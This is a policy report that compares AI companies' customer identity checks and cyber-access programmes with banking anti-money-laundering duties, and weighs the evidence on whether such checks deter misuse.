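China requires much of what the June directive assumed Anthropic already had. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide internet access, telephone service, online publishing or messaging to obtain users' real identities and to refuse service to anyone who will not supply them. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services, in force since 10 January 2023, extended identity checks to software that generates text, images, sound or video. Article 9 requires providers to verify users by mobile phone number, identity-card number, business registration code or the state's online identity service, and bars them from offering publishing services to unverified users.

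A telephone number counts as identification because Chinese carriers must check a customer's identity before issuing one. The AI company sends a code to the user's phone and does not need to see an identity card. The police can ask the carrier who owns the number.

China's better-known Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are less explicit about identity checks than the deep-synthesis rules, which still apply. A draft published in April 2023 would have required providers to demand real identity information from users, but the final version dropped that sentence. The final version forbids providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping records that can identify a user.

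Article 14 of the Interim Measures is closer to banking law because it requires a provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service to warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. The measures cover companies that sell access through an API, but not organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Providers must therefore identify users and report some of them, but neither set of rules requires them to ask about a customer's occupation or who owns a corporate customer.

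Chinese regulators have enforced real-name rules against internet companies. In August 2017 the internet regulators of Beijing and Tianjin ordered the recruitment site Boss Zhipin to correct its practices, in part because it had let people post without verifying them. That case predates the AI rules and shows only that regulators have been willing to enforce the underlying duty to verify users. Resellers may be a gap in the AI rules, as they were for Anthropic, because a verified phone number may belong to the reseller rather than the user.

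The Chinese rules also serve a wider purpose than preventing hacking or weapons development. "Illegal activities" in China include political speech that other countries protect, so police can use the same records to find dissidents as well as thieves. Any government that adopted this mechanism would have to define much more narrowly what developers must report.

### What the EU and two American states require

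The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models without requiring developers to identify their users. All developers of these models must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can consider the number of registered users when deciding whether a model belongs in this group.

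The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring customer checks. The Commission published it in July 2025, and developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to appropriate measures against systemic risks and gives examples, including releasing a model in stages by "limiting API access to vetted users". A signatory could instead filter harmful requests, train the model to refuse them or use another effective measure. The code also lets developers decide what vetting means, so an email address from a known company might be enough.

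California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, does not require customer checks. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons. All covered developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

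California could still end up requiring identity checks from a particular company, because it can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. A developer whose framework promises to give a dangerous ability only to customers with verified identities could be fined for skipping the verification. The risk of a fine also gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

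New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The state placed its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks' controls on money laundering. The office's staff will know how customer-checking programmes work, but the Act does not let them require one from an AI developer.

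California addresses users' ages in separate laws. SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to remind users they know are minors that they are talking to software. AB 1043 requires companies such as Apple and Google, from 2027, to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device and pass an age bracket to the apps on that device. The adult setting up the device states the user's age and does not have to prove it. A bracket such as 13 to 15 can help an app protect children, but it does not help identify a hacker.

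### Bills in Congress

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go much further on age. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0. As introduced, the bill would require everyone who uses an AI chatbot to have an account. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until users supplied verifiable age information, and check new users' ages at sign-up. They could use a government identity document or another reliable method, but not a birth date the user typed in. The bill would bar minors from using AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship or a romantic relationship.

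The bill aims to protect children, but it would also end anonymous chatbot use for adults. It would do little against the misuse that worries supporters of KYC, because a 26-year-old hacker would pass an age check, and so would the adult owners of 25,000 accounts in a proxy network. The bill would limit companies to the data they need to check age, so a company that followed it closely might avoid keeping the names and document numbers that investigators would want.

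The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported and the House passed in January 2026, concerns foreign access and does not address users' ages. It could give Commerce the authority that critics of the June directive said the department lacked, but only if a model or its output counted as a controlled item. BIS would then decide how developers must establish who their users are and where they are located.

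The GUARD Act would require developers to establish a customer's age, and the Remote Access Security Act could make a customer's nationality or location relevant. Neither bill would create the full set of duties that banks have, because a developer could comply with both without asking what a customer intended to do.

Both bills will lapse if they have not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the Congress elected in November would have to start again. Hawley and Blumenthal were not up for election and can reintroduce the GUARD Act. Its unanimous committee vote suggests that it depends less than most bills on which party has a majority. The elections do not affect Commerce's power to send "is informed" letters. Congress could limit that power by statute, but President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

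## What do AI companies already check on their own account?

OpenAI and Anthropic ask some customers for identity documents, although no American law requires it. Both run trusted access programmes, which let vetted security professionals use models for hacking tasks that the companies block for everyone else. Most of the detailed checking happens in these programmes, so an ordinary customer may never encounter it.

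### Identity documents and selfies

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, a check on API customers who wanted its most advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), a customer needed a government ID from a country that OpenAI's API supports, and could use each ID for only one organisation every 90 days. Singh reported in *Business Standard* that OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use of its models and warned that some organisations would not qualify.

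Under the current, stricter conditions in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person may verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who attempt several. Under the 90-day rule, one person could have verified four organisations in a year, so 250 people could have produced 1,000 verified accounts, which would now take 1,000 people. The change hinders the proxy networks that Anthropic accused of distillation, at least for models that OpenAI offers only to verified customers.

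OpenAI can ask an individual user for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions. It accepts only original, physical documents, not scans, screenshots or digital driver's licences, and may also ask for a selfie. For a business check, it may ask for the legal name, address, registration or tax number and official documents, which it may compare with government registers.

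Anthropic began checking some users' identities in about April 2026. The earliest copy of its help page in a user's comparison on Diffchecker, *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, is from 13 April. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to verify their identity when opening certain features, during a routine "platform integrity" check, or for other safety and compliance reasons. They need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying a business must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

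Anthropic uses Persona, an identity-checking company in San Francisco, and OpenAI uses it too. Persona may collect:

- a government ID and a selfie or video;
- business details;
- technical data such as the internet address and browser;
- information from third parties.

The company that orders the check decides what Persona asks for. For Anthropic, Persona stores the ID and selfie on its own systems, where Anthropic staff can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this material.

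Anthropic's privacy notice of June 2026 made identity checks part of the terms for consumer accounts from 8 July. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* excludes business and API customers, who have separate contracts. Anthropic may collect data including the ID and its number, photographs or video of the user, and a "facial geometry template", a set of measurements that software uses to compare faces. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* notes that Anthropic does not say what triggers a check. This makes the checks harder to avoid, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic chooses people fairly. According to The State of AI, the policy also sets no retention period for the documents, selfies or face templates.

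OpenAI has made a clearer promise about its age checks on ChatGPT users, which also go through Persona. PC Gamer's *Following Discord's suit, OpenAI will also predict your age* quotes the company as saying that Persona deletes the documents after verification. OpenAI learns that the user is an adult, and may receive a date of birth, but does not see the ID. That is enough for an age check, but to recognise a banned customer who returns, a company has to keep some record to compare them with.

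### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because it is dual-use. Since April 2026, the company has made exceptions for selected customers.

The most exclusive access programme was Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview. In June, it added about 150 more in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The partners are well known, which reduces the risk of admitting an impostor, but an honest security firm with a dozen clients could not have qualified.

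Smaller companies could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which originally removed some blocks from Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Cycode, a security company that joined, explains that Anthropic still blocked ransomware code and mass data theft for everyone, and lifted blocks only on work with clear defensive uses. The process could be quite informal. In an email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told an applicant called Fintable that it had reviewed the details submitted and would no longer block basic penetration testing by default. The approval covered only one account.

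On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes and divided access into three tiers, all of which include its Mythos models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
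| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) adds that the Red Team tier still automatically blocks deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems.

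Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyberattack. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times under each set of safeguards. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded 34 times. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this matches the model's 67.6 percent success rate with no safeguards.

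Anthropic takes these results as evidence that it can safely share strong abilities more widely. The results also show that safety depends heavily on which customers it chooses. On these challenges, a criminal who obtained Red Team Access would have had a model as useful as an unprotected one, and only monitoring or the blocks on especially destructive acts could have stopped them.

The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for the models they already use. Officials had already drawn up a list in June of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5, so the new tier makes the government's role more regular. Anthropic has not published the criteria officials apply or said whether they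 can veto an applicant.

Some customers can benefit from the models without any of these checks. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user steer the model directly. The company therefore started building Mythos into security products that return only a specific result, such as a suggested repair. A hospital that uses such a product cannot ask the model to write an attack, so its supplier has less need to investigate the hospital.

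### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI opened its cyber models to more people than Anthropic did from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's narrow release in April with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which was adding tiers that gave users stronger capabilities if they went through more verification. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks.

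Blue customers get fewer refusals from several general models, but not from Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable. OpenAI reduces Astra's refusals only for Red customers, but says it is working on extending this to Blue. Red customers can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, and some have separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. Even after approval, the reduced safeguards apply only once an administrator or user switches them on, so an employee doing unrelated work keeps the ordinary ones.

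Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device they need to sign in. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply, a month longer than it had first announced. Criminals would have good reason to steal a verified account, but a stolen password is useless without the key. The owner could still lend the key to someone.

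OpenAI asks organisations about their security work, their capabilities and how they plan to use the models. It forbids them to resell access, pass on other people's requests or build the reduced safeguards into a product for outside customers. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

### A penetration-testing firm applies

The hospital-security firm would have to apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access, because penetration testing is its main business. It would need an API or Enterprise account, and one administrator would apply for the whole firm. The Canadian founder could apply with her Ohio driver's licence, a selfie, and the firm's name, address and registration number.

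Anthropic asks for the identity of the person applying and, unlike a bank, does not list ownership among the details it needs.

Next the firm must prove what it does. An established company can show one recognised credential, such as an accreditation for penetration testing or recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one needs all of the following:

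- a business registration at least a year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security;
- a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, which may have confidential parts blacked out.

If only one founder had a certificate, the firm would have to hire another tester or pay for the other founder's training. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a certification directory, and usually does not accept a screenshot or LinkedIn profile. This is much more evidence than Claude had about the GTG-1002 operators, who only said that they worked for a security firm. The blacked-out contract is probably the weakest evidence, because the hospital that could confirm it might be hard to identify.

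The firm must also declare that it checks its employees' backgrounds, controls their devices, limits outgoing network traffic, replaces its API keys at least weekly and uses phishing-resistant logins. It may receive Defense Access while Anthropic considers the rest of the application.

Approval for Red Team Access covers only a customer's own systems, so it would still not let the firm work for hospitals. For that, the firm would need a second approval to offer a "managed service". It would have to explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to decide on these requests in about a week. Only the firm's staff would use Claude, and the hospitals would receive finished reports. The firm could lose access if it started work for clients before Anthropic approved the service.

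Anthropic's examples of systems that require Specialized Access do not include hospitals. The firm might reasonably be unsure whether a network connected to ventilators requires it, and would have to ask.

Once it had access, the firm would give it to the testers named in its application, up to a limit of 75 users, including all administrators. If the firm exceeded the limit, all its users would lose access until it complied. Anthropic would store the users' requests, and software would flag suspicious ones, which a person could review. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected firm keeps the ordinary models and may apply again after seven days.

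An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, explained more about who might be refused. Anthropic considers whether the applicant's work is mainly defensive, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, and whether a government might force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These factors are similar to those in a bank's risk profile of a customer, although a bank uses the profile mainly to decide how closely to watch an account.

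### What cloud companies know and how long they keep it

In *Beyond Training*, a study of ways to govern AI models in use, Ansari (2026) surveyed the records that providers keep. All four companies he examined, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, can link requests to an account. He calls this "authenticated account identity and request tracing, not full regulatory KYC", and rates it as ready for use, meaning that commercial versions already exist. Many customers reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, which identifies callers through the same access-management system that it uses for its other cloud services and keeps an audit trail.

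The periods for which companies keep requests vary widely. The last two rows come from Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*.

| Service | Normal retention period |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 30 days for abuse monitoring |
| Models on Google's cloud | 90 days for abuse monitoring |
| Designated powerful models on Google's cloud, including Claude Mythos | 60 days |
| Claude consumer plans, if the user does not allow training on chats | 30 days |
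| Claude consumer plans, if the user allows it | Five years |

OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from its monitoring logs or have nothing kept at all. Anthropic's five-year data retention period for consumer plans applies only if users agree to help improve Claude, so it is of little use for investigating suspicious users, who can decline.

Anthropic requires data retention in the Cyber Verification Program, but exempts organisations that already have permission to use its Fable or Mythos models without retention. It also plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud space that they control. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet let Anthropic's staff review automated safety flags, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who are exempt from retention.

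Anthropic vets Cyber Verification Program applicants itself, even when they buy Claude from Google, Microsoft or another reseller. The customer links its cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal and runs a command to prove it controls the account. Google Cloud customers must also agree to share data with Anthropic. These steps let Anthropic identify customers who buy through a reseller, which it could not do for customers of the proxy services used for distillation.

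Ansari leaves out Microsoft because it mainly repackages OpenAI's models with its own business controls. He also doesn't cover Meta or xAI. The attacker who targeted South Korean banks used xAI's Grok model. Any checks at Meta would miss users of its open-weight models anyway.

### How close does this come to banking?

| Duty of a US bank | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Some models, programmes and accounts | Some features, programmes and accounts |
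| Identify beneficial owners | Not among its published requirements | Not among its published requirements |
| Understand the customer's purpose | For Daybreak applicants | For Cyber Verification Program applicants, with evidence for the higher tiers |
| Monitor the account | Yes | Yes, with data retention normally required in the cyber programme |
| Report suspicious customers to an authority | No general duty | No general duty, but a promise to the US government |
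| Have the customer checks independently tested | No published test | No published test |

The cyber programmes ask new customers for proof of professional skill, which no bank does. They fall short of a bank's checks mainly after accepting a customer. A bank has to report suspicious customers, whereas under its June promise Anthropic decides what is serious enough to report, and either company could close a dangerous customer's account without telling anyone.

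Both companies have had some outside scrutiny. Anthropic holds information security certificates, including SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, which auditors award after examining a company's controls. These certificates concern how a company protects information, so they don't show whether it would detect a forged licence.

Anthropic gives customers better options than OpenAI does for challenging a decision they think is mistaken. It allows several attempts at an identity check, offers a form for appealing against a ban and lets rejected cyber applicants reapply. According to OpenAI's help pages, staff cannot override or explain a verification result. As of August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals for Daybreak. US identification rules do not give rejected bank customers a right of appeal either, but those customers can usually find another bank that offers much the same service. Rejected AI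 customers have fewer alternatives, because few companies sell a model as capable as Astra or Mythos.

Some OpenAI users have complained about its identity checks. On the company's forum, ryanlldridge wrote that OpenAI had rejected a screen capture of an ID and that the organisation could not try again. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, another user said that Persona had accepted their documents in August 2025 but OpenAI still refused access. OpenAI warns that passing verification is only one condition for using some models. These complaints show that such refusals happen, but not how often.

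OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the people affected, some of whom had to apply again under the current rules. It apologised and called this "our error", but did not say how many people this involved or whether anyone had misused the access. Neither company's programme pages list the number of applicants it approves, refuses or later removes. Anthropic's 50 benchmark attempts per tier measure what its safeguards block after it has sorted its customers. Nobody outside the companies can yet measure how well they sort customers.

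## Would identity checks stop the people they are aimed at?

Banks have checked their customers for decades, and their experience is the best guide to what similar checks might achieve at AI companies. The results are mostly discouraging, since banks spend a great deal on these checks, the authorities recover very little criminal money, and researchers have found no sign that laundering is becoming rarer. But investigators use the banks' records constantly, and some studies have found that people avoid places where they have to reveal who they are.

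### What banks spend and what investigators get

Cato's case against broad KYC duties for AI companies relies partly on three figures for one year from its blog post, Anthony's *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026): $59 billion in compliance costs, 28 million reports to the government, and only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. That is more than $200 million per investigation, but all three figures need some explanation.

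Only about one in six of the reports concerns suspicious activity. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, 21.5 million routine reports of large cash transactions, and 1.8 million reports that account holders filed on their own foreign accounts.

Anthony did not have the IRS case count for 2025, so he estimated it at 2,631 by averaging earlier years. FinCEN says 11.7 percent of the cases IRS criminal investigators opened that year began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, which would be about 308 cases. Anthony's figure of 275 counts only cases that began with a suspicious activity report. Both figures exclude other agencies. FinCEN also counts 5,957 FBI arrests of people connected with the reports, but does not say how many of those cases began with a report.

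The $59 billion comes from a study by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, and covers work against financial crime in general. Banks would do some of that work without a law, because fraud costs them money. The US Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks and found that verifying identities accounted for 29 percent of their compliance costs on average, and reporting for 28 percent. If the same share held across the industry, identity checks would cost about $17 billion of the $59 billion.

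The IRS (2026) presents the same data as a success. Its criminal investigators searched the filings in 94 percent of their cases, and found at least one on the main suspect in almost 89 percent. Cases that used the filings ended in conviction 98 percent of the time. However, a restaurant owner who deposits his takings can have a cash report on file, so a match does not prove that the report helped. The IRS also gives no conviction rate for cases without filings.

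An earlier GAO survey is better evidence that the reports are useful. According to *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024), it sampled more than 5,000 staff at six law enforcement agencies, and 72 percent of those who replied had used the reports in ongoing work. Anthony is unimpressed by this kind of use. He recalls a former FinCEN director learning that the FBI valued the data as a source of verified names and addresses, which made it "about as useful as a phone book". But the South Korean police lacked that kind of information when they tried to identify the person who used AI tools to attack the country's banks.

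Anthony also argues that investigators who already have a suspect should get a warrant. This is a good argument against sending the government millions of reports in advance, but a weaker one against identifying customers, because a warrant cannot produce a name the company never recorded. An AI law could require developers to identify some customers and keep the records without copying banks' system of automatic reports.

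### Why the amounts seized reveal little about deterrence

Other critics compare how much money authorities seize with how much criminals make. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Ronald Pol's estimate that authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal money a year, or 0.1 percent, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Judge and Kashyap cite a United Nations estimate of 0.2 percent and a Europol estimate of 1.1 percent, the highest they mention. The estimates differ partly because nobody knows how much criminal money there is.

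Even an accurate figure for the share of laundered money seized would not measure deterrence. Judge and Kashyap explain that a very effective system might seize little because few people would try to launder money, while a very ineffective one might seize large sums and miss far more. If the rules had deterred half the world's launderers, the authorities might still be seizing 0.1 percent of the remaining money. Counts of investigations and arrests have the same limitation, because they leave out people who were deterred.

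Judge and Kashyap have no doubt that the rules deter some crime. They base this on what investigators would lose without the rules, since there is no comparable country without them to measure against. Nazzari and Reuter (2025) are more pessimistic in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, and Reuter told Maryland Today that the results were "somewhere between disappointing and wretched". They found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive, although the system does help the police pursue criminal enterprises.

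Poor data makes the disagreement hard to settle. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) criticises the federal government for not collecting comprehensive figures on financial crime across its agencies. A government that required checks at AI companies could do better by deciding before the checks begin what to count, such as how many banned customers come back and how long it takes to find them.

### Do more reports lead to more convictions?

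*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared 28 European Union countries, using reports from 2006 to 2014 and convictions up to 2016. It found no reliable relationship between the two after accounting for their rise over time and for fixed differences between countries. Without those adjustments, countries with more reports appeared to have more convictions, though each additional report added less. The number of reports per person more than tripled on average during those years.

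One explanation is that banks file reports to protect themselves. Jensen and colleagues describe a model by the economist Előd Takáts in which large fines for missing a criminal lead banks to report almost everything, and the useful reports get lost among the rest. They also cite a comparison in which reports increased while convictions fell in the United States, and reports fell while convictions increased in the Netherlands, where regulators and banks cooperate more. Two countries are too few to prove the point, but the comparison suggests an AI law should not measure success by the number of reports.

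The researchers studied reports, not identification, and their data ended a decade ago. Their result does not rule out that identification deters criminals who would otherwise open accounts.

Another explanation for the poor results is that many banks do the checks badly. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up shell companies and emailed banks around the world to ask for accounts. Some of the companies had features that suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The banks treated the two groups almost the same in how often they replied, offered their services and properly identified the owners. Offering the banks more money also made little difference, so greed does not explain the result. The researchers suggest that the banks were following routines without thinking much about the customer.

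Greed does seem to matter in other cases. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), summarising Nazzari and Reuter's review, notes that launderers are often profitable customers and that regulators have fined almost every large American and West European bank. TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy in October 2024 and faced over $3 billion in penalties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026).

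An AI developer has more to gain from a reseller that brings in thousands of customers than from a hacker, who might pay the same subscription as anyone else and could cause a scandal. Regulators would therefore need to watch especially closely how developers check their resellers.

### Places where identification did deter people

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the UK required foreign companies that owned British property to name their ultimate owners in a public register. *The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) compares purchases by companies based in tax havens with purchases by other foreign companies. The tax-haven companies bought less after the government announced the law, and the amount of property they held fell by about 5 percent relative to the others. The decline remained even without the tax havens most popular with Russians, so sanctions alone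 probably did not cause it.

The buyers did not appear to switch to suspicious British companies. But most existing owners did not sell, and a significant share of companies kept their real owners off the register. The effect was smaller in tax havens where more companies had kept their owners off it.

The same researchers found no such effect from a US programme. From 2016, FinCEN required title insurers in certain counties to report who was behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. An earlier paper had found that these purchases fell by 66 percent. Brookings' *The impact of Treasury's pilot program* attributes that result to an error in counting companies and reports no clear change once the error is corrected. Insurers did not have to verify the names they collected, and FinCEN waited three years before examining whether they were complying. By 2018, they had reported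 only 87 percent of the purchases they should have.

Brookings gives two examples of stronger effects elsewhere. Deposits in tax havens fell by 11 to 22 percent when banks there had to identify the ultimate owners of accounts. New registrations of Scottish limited partnerships, which money launderers had been misusing, fell by more than 70 percent when the UK required the partnerships to name their owners. Some of the money will have gone to other countries or into other kinds of company.

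The contrast between the British and American property rules is the most useful evidence for AI policy, because the two rules had similar aims and the same people studied both. It suggests that asking for a name does little unless the company checks it. Collin and colleagues also think the British register worked partly because it was public. AI companies could not publish their customer lists, so they would lack the deterrent of journalists and neighbours being able to inspect them.

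### Cato's eight premises

In November, the Cato Institute listed eight premises that it thinks a KYC mandate depends on and argued that they do not hold for AI.

| Premise of a KYC mandate | Cato's objection when applied to AI |
|---|---|
| People can normally do business without a duty to keep records | None |
| Some kinds of transaction carry a higher risk of crime | Regulators cannot easily separate risky cyber work from the routine kind |
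| Other ways to reduce the risk are missing or inadequate | Nobody has properly tested them |
| Authorities need to know more about customers to act in time | Banks collect a great deal of information with little result |
| Companies can tell exactly when a customer is doing the risky thing | Attackers and defenders make identical requests, and criminals lie about who they are |
| Companies will not collect unnecessary information or misuse it | Logs of cyber work would reveal customers' weaknesses |
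| Finding a crime leads to enforcement | Foreign criminals are beyond the reach of US courts, and agencies lack staff |
| Enforcement serves the public | Agencies may avoid hard cases and pursue small companies |

Cato's alternatives are heavier penalties, more money for existing agencies, and better security for potential victims. Better security would probably have stopped the attacks on the South Korean banks, but it takes years to reach organisations with old equipment and small budgets. The best reply on penalties is that they don't deter people who expect to remain anonymous, so they work better when someone has recorded the offender's name. Cato is right that governments should test these measures, but they could also test KYC easily, because OpenAI and Anthropic already check some of their customers and could publish the results.

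Cato's argument about the banks' poor results is strong on reports and thresholds. Congress ordered the Treasury in 1994 to cut cash reports by at least 30 percent, found in 2001 that the number of reports was again hindering law enforcement, and in 2020 ordered a review of the $10,000 threshold. According to Judge and Kashyap, the threshold has stayed the same since 1970, so inflation has extended the rule to transactions of lower real value. A threshold for AI could become outdated within a year or two as ordinary models acquire abilities that once seemed exceptional. BlueDot Impact's proposal to drop a check when an ability is no longer dangerous would help, provided the law required someone to make that decision.

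Cato compares AI users with bank customers who split large cash deposits to stay under the reporting threshold. An AI user could spread a task across accounts, companies or open-weight models, which would be easier to do and harder to notice. Banks partly counter splitting by adding up a customer's cash transactions for the day. The IRS found at least one report based on such a total in 89 percent of the cases where the main suspect had any cash report. An AI company could also add up requests across accounts, and verified identities would help it know which accounts belonged to the same person.

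Customers who split their work between AI companies are harder to catch. According to FinCEN, more than 7,200 financial institutions are registered to share suspicions with one another, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports mentioned this sharing. This suggests that AI developers might not use a similar arrangement much if they had one.

A US developer can close an account or withhold an answer without a subpoena, which is a good reply to Cato's objection about foreign criminals. Police who find a money launderer have to recover money that has already moved, whereas a developer that refuses an unverified user's request for attack code prevents that use of its model. Prosecution would matter mainly for amateurs within reach of the police.

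Whether enforcement would serve the public depends on what the law required agencies to do. Cato fears that understaffed agencies would go after start-ups, which can least afford the compliance costs. A law could require identity checks only from the few developers whose models have dangerous abilities, and those tend to be large companies.

Cato nevertheless accepts KYC in one situation, when a developer gives a small number of partners early access to its most capable systems. It thinks knowing who those partners are is sensible, and finds this use of KYC particularly compelling. Project Glasswing was such a scheme. Cato and supporters of narrow checks therefore disagree less than it first appears, and their disagreement is about how many customers a scheme can add before Cato's objections apply. Red Team Access, which takes applications from security firms of any size, is probably near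 that limit.

### One million accounts and 100 criminals

Arithmetic supports Cato's preference for small groups. Suppose an AI company has one million accounts and criminals control 100 of them. The company's test is unusually good. It flags 99 percent of the criminals and only 1 percent of everyone else.

The test catches 99 of the 100 criminals. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 innocent customers, or 9,999 people. Only about one alarm in a hundred is correct, even though the test is 99 percent accurate for both groups, because there are so many more innocent customers. Statisticians call the share of criminals among all customers the base rate, and people who forget it trust alarms too much.

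If a reviewer spends half an hour on each alarm, the company needs about 5,000 hours of review, or two to three people working for a year. A large developer could afford that. With 200 million accounts and the same base rate, it would need about 500 people for a year. It would have to repeat much of the work whenever it ran the test again.

The same test raises far fewer alarms in a small vetted group. The table covers a group of 1,000 members, first with the same base rate as before and then with one ten times higher. The higher rate reflects that criminals would try especially hard to join a group with access to dangerous abilities.

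| | All accounts | Vetted group, same base rate | Vetted group, ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Criminals | 100 | 0.1 on average | 1 |
| Criminals flagged | 99 | 0.1 on average | 1 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 9,999 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1 percent | 1 percent | 9 percent |

Vetting helps because ten alarms are few enough for staff to phone each customer and ask what happened, even though the alarms are no more reliable in the middle column than in the first. The company also knows what each customer said they would be doing, so it can ignore attack code from a penetration tester and investigate the same code from an accountant.

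Information about customers could also help with the original million if the company used it as a second test. Suppose reviewers compared each flagged customer's activity with the customer's verified business, and cleared 99 percent of the innocent customers but also 10 percent of the criminals. About 89 criminals and 100 innocent customers would remain flagged, so almost half of the remaining alarms would be correct. This is the best statistical argument for knowing customers' occupations as well as their names. But it assumes that the second test clears no more than 10 percent of the criminals, and a criminal with a convincing false business would be prepared for it.

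If a law fined companies for missing criminals but not for reporting innocent people, the companies would have little reason to carry out the second test. They could send all 10,098 names to the government, as the banks in Takáts's model do.

### What does a false identity cost?

Some people will pass an identity check by using someone else's identity. How much the check affects them depends on how many identities they need and what each one costs. The prices below are hypothetical.

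| Price per verified identity | 1 account | 1,000 accounts | 25,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| $50 | $50 | $50,000 | $1.25 million |
| $500 | $500 | $500,000 | $12.5 million |

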